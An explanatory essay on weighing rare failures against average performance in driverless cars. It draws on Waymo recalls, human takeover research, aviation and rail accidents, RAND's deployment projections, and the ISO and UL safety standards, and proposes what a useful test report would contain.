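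On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department cited three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November and one that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic the next day. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet, and was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

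Waymo said that the autumn closures led to no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in the injury statistics. Waymo's crash rate could keep falling even while its cars repeatedly drove towards people working on the road.

### The officer and the school bus

A second recall on 19 November concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault.

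This failure is hard to classify as one of perception or decision. The software read the signal correctly and was right that no officer was visible, but it lost the information that the order to stop still applied. A test on single images would never reveal this, since the software could label every frame correctly. The tester would have to show a sequence in which something important disappears from view, then check whether the system still takes it into account.

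The school-bus cases came from a software change. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explains that its cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. A software feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the software in some cars then wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus.

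The software perceived the bus correctly but made a mistake in its prediction and the decision based on it. The feature had not caused this problem until another part of the software changed, which supports Koopman's warning that an update can invalidate earlier experience. Because Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, the fault reached streets in several cities within weeks.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to its cars passing stopped school buses, and of no collisions. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports more incidents from local records. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes by 1 December, and Atlanta's schools had counted six. The Austin district's lawyer wrote that one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the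 road.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall. The association of state school-transport directors has estimated around 40 million illegal passes a year, extrapolating from one-day counts by bus drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 12 illegal passes per million miles. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week, or some 30 million between the start of the school year and December, so its 26 recorded passes come to about 0.9 per million miles.

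That comparison favors Waymo, because it divides the incidents recorded in two cities by the miles driven in all of its cities. If a tenth of the miles were in Austin, the rate there would be nearly 7 per million. Some passes may also have gone unrecorded, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been earlier ones. So the cars were possibly no worse than people at stopping for school buses, and perhaps better. They still had a specific fault that anyone could have exposed by testing the new release with a stopped school bus for long enough.

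Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" Waymo finished the installation. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter.

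### Can a human supervisor catch the failures?

If people and machines fail for different reasons, a person watching the machine should catch many of its mistakes. The laboratory comparisons of vision support this, since networks and people shared few errors. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) provides some direct evidence from 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with trained drivers on board. Whenever a driver took over, the company simulated what the car would have done alone. It counted 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 more in the simulations, so the drivers probably prevented about 29 contacts.

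Those people were paid to watch a system that still needed them fairly often. Attention is harder to sustain when failures are rarer. In a wartime experiment that Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. The crash combined a worst case for the machine's perception with distraction, an ordinary human failure.

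Even a supervisor who gets a warning needs time to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 65 mph, a car covers about 78 metres in that time. Here too, the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked people in a simulator to take over without any urgency. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, in which the same car would travel nearly 750 metres.

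These times are measured from the warning, but the most worrying failures produce no warning. If a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, nothing triggers an alert. In San Antonio, by contrast, the software had detected the water, so the car could have stopped and requested help. A supervisor who relies on alerts can therefore help only when the software detects a problem.

Better automation can make a human supervisor less effective without making the whole system worse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a car fails once every 10 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through every 100 hours. Developers then improve the car until it fails only once every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor, now bored, catches only half the failures, so one gets through every 2,000 hours. The car has become 100 times more reliable, but the car and supervisor together have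 become only 20 times more reliable. An estimate of the supervisor's success rate from early testing therefore shouldn't be applied to a mature system.

Waymo's driverless service uses remote assistance workers, who answer queries from its cars but don't drive them. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

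In this case the car stopped correctly and the human fallback introduced the error. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. They probably had human drivers, and some may have followed another driver's example, which suggests that people's failures are not always individual. The incident came after the November correction, so at least one of the later school-bus cases had a cause that no change to the car's prediction software could have removed.

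### Rail, aviation and medicine

Aviation offers the closest parallel, because thousands of aircraft can share one design. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software was standard on the 737 MAX, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

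Pilots usually have more time than drivers to take over, but time isn't always enough. In 2009 ice blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. Having three sets of probes gave little protection because the same ice made them fail almost together, just as fog can affect several sensors on a car. The autopilot switched off, and the crew had more than four minutes before impact, but they misunderstood the situation and lost control. All 228 people on board died.

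The contrast between automated and human drivers is weaker for railways. A train on a closed track meets far fewer unexpected things than a car does, and stopping is usually safe, so designers can make the system stop the train whenever its readings are uncertain. That helps only if the system detects the problem. In Washington in 2009, the track equipment failed to detect a stopped train. The automatic controls let the next train run towards it, its operator braked too late, and nine people died.

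A similar contrast exists in medicine. Doctors get tired and differ in skill, while hospitals that buy the same model share its faults. A model that relies on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung can miss untreated patients in every hospital that uses it. Supervision is more promising than in driving because radiologists generally have more time than drivers to disagree with the model. But a shared fault may take longer to notice, because missed diagnoses in seven hospitals can look like unrelated mistakes, whereas seven cars in a closed lane attract the police.

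## How should rare failures and average performance be weighed before deployment?

An automated system can make mistakes that no attentive person would make and still do less harm than the people it replaces. To find out whether it does, we have to add up the harm from every condition it will meet:

expected harm = sum over all conditions of (exposure × failure probability × severity)

Exposure is how often the system meets a condition, failure probability is how often it fails under that condition, and severity is the harm a failure causes.

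If the test images are typical of real use, a perception system's average score reflects how often each kind of input occurs and how likely the system is to fail on it, but not how much harm a failure would cause. A score based only on the worst cases doesn't reflect how often those cases occur.

Car engineers already use a rough version of the formula. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for electronic malfunctions, they rate each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, from 1 to 4 for exposure, and from 1 to 3 for how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm. In the table that Lohn reproduces, ratings that sum to 10 give level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less needs no special level. Adding the ratings works like multiplying the underlying quantities if each step up in a rating multiplies its quantity by a similar factor. The level determines how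 low the failure probability has to be. A driverless car has no driver to prevent harm, so some of its hazards move to stricter levels. Lohn notes that a developer can compensate by reducing exposure, for example by keeping the cars in sunny, dry places.

### Safer than people, except in heavy rain

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. An automated system has 1 in ordinary conditions and 50 in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of its miles. Its average is

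0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49

The system's average crash rate favours deployment. But heavy rain causes a third of its crashes, and if the developer keeps the system out of heavy rain, the crash rate falls to 1 per million miles.

What the restriction costs depends on what happens to the rainy trips. If passengers stay at home, they lose a trip but nobody crashes. If people drive instead, the result depends on how well they drive in heavy rain. The table gives injury crashes per million miles of travel for two possibilities, both with the same human average of 4:

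| Who drives | People have 4 crashes per million miles in heavy rain | People have 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| The system everywhere | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| The system, with people taking over in heavy rain | 1.03 | 1.99 |

In the last column, the restriction makes travel more dangerous because the system, though very poor in heavy rain, still crashes less often than people do. The break-even point is a human crash rate of 50, so a developer who wants to justify the restriction needs the human rate in heavy rain as well as the overall one.

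The system also has to recognise the condition. If it detects only half of the heavy rain and drives through the rest, its rate is 1.25 instead of 1. If it also mistakes 2% of ordinary miles for heavy rain, it would refuse to drive about twice as many ordinary miles as rainy ones. A company can use weather forecasts to avoid heavy rain, but it has no forecast for a construction zone that opened an hour ago. Lohn adds that detecting unfamiliar inputs is most useful when the system has a fallback, such as a driver or a second kind of sensor. A car that recognises the danger but can only stop in a fast lane creates another hazard.

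Either of two changes to the example would reverse the decision without altering the system. In a city where heavy rain made up 7% of the miles, the system would average 4.43 injury crashes per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 4, though people would probably crash more there too. The decision would also reverse if a crash in heavy rain did ten times as much harm as any other, whoever was driving, and people crashed equally often in all weather. The harm per million miles would then equal that of 5.99 ordinary injury crashes for the system and 4.36 for people, even though the system would still crash less often.

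### The lives lost by waiting

The best argument for deploying on a better average is that people keep dying while developers work on the rare cases. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States:

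| | Early release | Waiting until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than people | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In all 500 of the model's scenarios, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term, and in most it also saved more in the near term. One reason is that drivers take decades to replace their cars, so a late start means many more years of human driving. Another is the model's assumption that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road.

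These are projections based on assumptions, and the early date has already passed. Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, though RAND says this did not influence the report. The basic argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, because delaying any system that is safer than the people it would replace leads to more deaths.

It is hard to know whether a car is safer than a human driver, and RAND itself says there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for showing a death rate 20% below the human one. Showing a rate 10% below would take at least four times as many miles. Nobody could drive that far before release, so a policy of "release at 10% safer" would have to rely on other evidence.

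Rare conditions make the estimate even less certain. A one-million-mile test of the hypothetical system would have a 61% chance of including no injury crashes in heavy rain.

An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 50, but deaths among road workers rise from 2 to 10. The workers could fairly object to bearing a new risk for other people's benefit. A defender of the average could answer that 58 fewer people die each year among everyone else, and that those people matter just as much even though nobody can name them. Both points seem partly right, which is a reason to limit the risk to each group of road users as well as the total risk.

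Failures that a whole fleet shares, such as those in closed freeway lanes, could cause many crashes at once and destroy public trust. Kalra accepted that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect.

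On RAND's figures, releasing driverless cars early would save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of a public backlash was above 47%. This assumes that a backlash would keep the cars off the road until after 2070, so that early release would save nobody. Public trust is therefore a good reason to avoid conspicuous failures but, on these figures, a weak reason to wait twenty years.

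A developer often has options between releasing the system everywhere and holding it back. In the invented example, holding it back for a year to fix the rain problem would result in 2.51 more injury crashes for every million miles that people drove instead of the system. The repaired system would then prevent 0.49 more crashes per million miles than the unrepaired one, so at constant mileage it would take about five years to make up for the delay. If people drive reasonably well in rain, releasing the system immediately for dry weather only is better than releasing it everywhere or holding it back. Testing by condition can therefore speed up deployment as well as delay it.

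### Why not simply minimise the worst case?

A rule that always chose the system with the best worst-case score would forbid almost any system. A pedestrian can step out in front of any moving car too late for it to stop, so every moving car has a condition in which it is certain to fail. The same is true of human drivers, so we can't use the rule to judge whether the system is better than they are. Only a car that never moves avoids this failure, but a patient could die if an ambulance stayed parked.

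A rule that picks the system with the best worst-case score can also choose the wrong one. Suppose one system fails in 90% of its encounters with every kind of obstacle. Another fails once in a million encounters, except with one very rare kind of obstacle that it always hits. The rule would choose the first system because its worst failure rate is 90% rather than 100%, even though the second would fail far less often overall.

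Worst-case results are more useful as limits. A regulator could require, for example, that a system's crash rate not exceed the human rate in any condition that makes up at least 0.1% of its miles. The invented system would fail this requirement if people crash less often than it does in heavy rain, and its developer would have to fix the problem or keep the system from driving in heavy rain. The regulator still has to choose the cutoff, and without one the limit would again forbid everything. Conditions below the cutoff still count toward the sum of expected harm, and a very rare condition can matter if a failure would kill many people.

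### What the standards require

The main standards call for both kinds of evidence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. It sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. The examples here come from the cases discussed earlier:

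| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car handles an ordinary dry road | Area 2: tests show that the car drives into flood water |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car copes with something nobody thought to test | Area 3: an update makes the car pass school buses, and nobody has noticed |

Checklists and searches move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2, where the developer can fix them or restrict the system. To estimate the risk that remains in Area 3, developers need tests, such as long drives in ordinary traffic, that aren't built around known problems. Deciding how many miles are enough is again difficult. ISO's 2021 draft gives an example of an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, an average of one accident per so many kilometres. A developer who follows the standard therefore has to investigate individual hazards and also show that the remaining risk is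 acceptable.

The standard leaves much of the method open. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, complain that it requires test data to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting such data. As of July 2026, the 2022 edition was still current and its successor was only a working draft, according to ISO's project entry.

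The standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, with evidence for each claim. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein found in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) that an early version required at least two perception metrics, the rate of missed objects and the rate of false detections, and that other metrics were optional. Both required rates are averages unless the developer breaks them down.

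ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three and deals with errors in the outputs of AI components. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep networks, in detail. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

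Regulators have adopted the general approach of ISO 21448 and UL 4600, though it is less clear that they rely on these documents. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver, and must keep monitoring it after release. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes the drafts as relying more on a safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is close to the language of the two standards, but the news reports mention neither, so a manufacturer can't assume that following the standards will satisfy the UN rules.

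Comparing a car with a competent driver instead of an average one could make a big difference. The average in RAND's comparison includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep, so a car could be 10% safer than that average and still be less safe than a competent driver.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain all backed the rules, and that a UN official expected them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's report gives a date about a month after adoption, possibly because the forum adopted the same rules under two separate agreements. China is also drafting mandatory national standards that build on the rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

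### Counting only the errors that can cause a crash

A safety case has to connect claims about a car's crash rate with measurements of its perception. Knowing that a detector finds 87% of traffic lights tells nobody how often the car will crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, proposed a way to bridge the gap, which starts from a named hazard and works back to the perception errors that could cause it. For each hazard, they multiply three numbers:

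crash risk = exposure to the situation × probability of the dangerous errors × probability that those errors end in a crash

This is the expected-harm formula for one hazard at a fixed severity, with the failure probability split in two. Salay and colleagues calculate the middle number separately for different conditions. A developer can use CV-HAZOP to help choose those conditions.

They worked through the hazard of a stopped car ahead. The system was a lidar detector on a simulated car with a top speed of 40 km/h, and the test data came from KITTI, which they describe as clear summer daytime driving in a small city. The calculation went as follows:

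1. A simulation showed that a crash could happen if the car stopped braking for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment. At ten frames per second, that is five frames.
2. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.
3. The detector's score counted only misses of the car directly ahead. A missed cyclist on the pavement made no difference to this hazard.
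4. The researchers measured the miss rate separately in crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and in all other scenes.
5. They added a margin for sampling error and calculated the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, the longest that the car would take to stop.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
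| Upper limit with 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses, at that limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Share of the total risk estimate | 11% | 89% |

Crowded scenes make up only about 3.5% of the data but account for most of the estimated risk. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, but 67 frames are so few that the upper limit is high. If 6,700 crowded frames had given the same miss rate, the total estimate would have fallen by almost 90% with no change to the detector. An average over all 1,546 frames would not have shown that more testing was most valuable in crowded scenes.

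The final result was a risk of 2.2 × 10^−7 per frame, at ten frames a second. Salay and colleagues assumed that the car approaches a stopped vehicle at every intersection, or every 500 metres. That gives about one crash in 10,000 approaches, or 5,000 kilometres, which would be far too many for a real car. However, this is an upper limit, and they made several pessimistic assumptions, including that 14 misses always cause a crash. The calculation therefore shows neither that the detector is safe enough nor that it is dangerous.

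Like the braking simulation described earlier, the calculation is too optimistic because it treats misses in successive frames as independent, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for unusual cars. If the detector failed to detect one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, the chance of a dangerous sequence would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their limit. They suggest separate calculations for typical and unusual cars. Their calculation covers only one hazard and leaves the risk from all the others as an unknown term in the total.

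The method is still a clear improvement on a general detection score, because anyone can see which number to challenge. It also suits systems that change often. After updating the detector, the developer has to remeasure the miss rates but can keep the test frames and most of the argument if the rest of the car hasn't changed.

### What a useful test report would contain

A report for somebody who has to approve a system should begin with the average and state the mix of conditions behind it. It should then give the result for each condition with the amount of testing. For the invented system, after ten million miles, that part might read:

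| Condition | Miles | Injury crashes | Rate per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 million | 15 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.5 |
| Ordinary | 9.9 million | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Heavy rain | 100,000 | 5 | 50 | 16 to 117 |
| Snow | 0 | none | unknown | unknown |

The entry for snow is important because snow would look like the safest condition if the report gave only the number of crashes. The report should also compare each rate with the human rate in the same condition, where anyone has measured it. For perception, it needs a similar table for each named hazard, with the number of frames or encounters and the share in which the system made a dangerous error.

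A test report should list failures found by search separately from the average score. Sahu and Carlan regard a falling score as a sign that newly added test cases are working, since good cases expose defects. If those cases were mixed into the average, a tester could therefore make the same system look better or worse by adding fewer or more of them, unless importance sampling corrected for this. The report should also say which factors the search could vary, how many tests it ran, what the failures had in common, and what the developer did about each group of failures.

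The last part should list the untested conditions and describe what the system will do if it encounters one. Sahu and Carlan recommend a monitor that checks for such inputs during operation, but the monitor needs its own test results, including how often it misses a condition and how often it raises a false alarm. If snow has not been tested, the approval should exclude it, and the developer should have to show what the car does when snow starts falling halfway through a trip.
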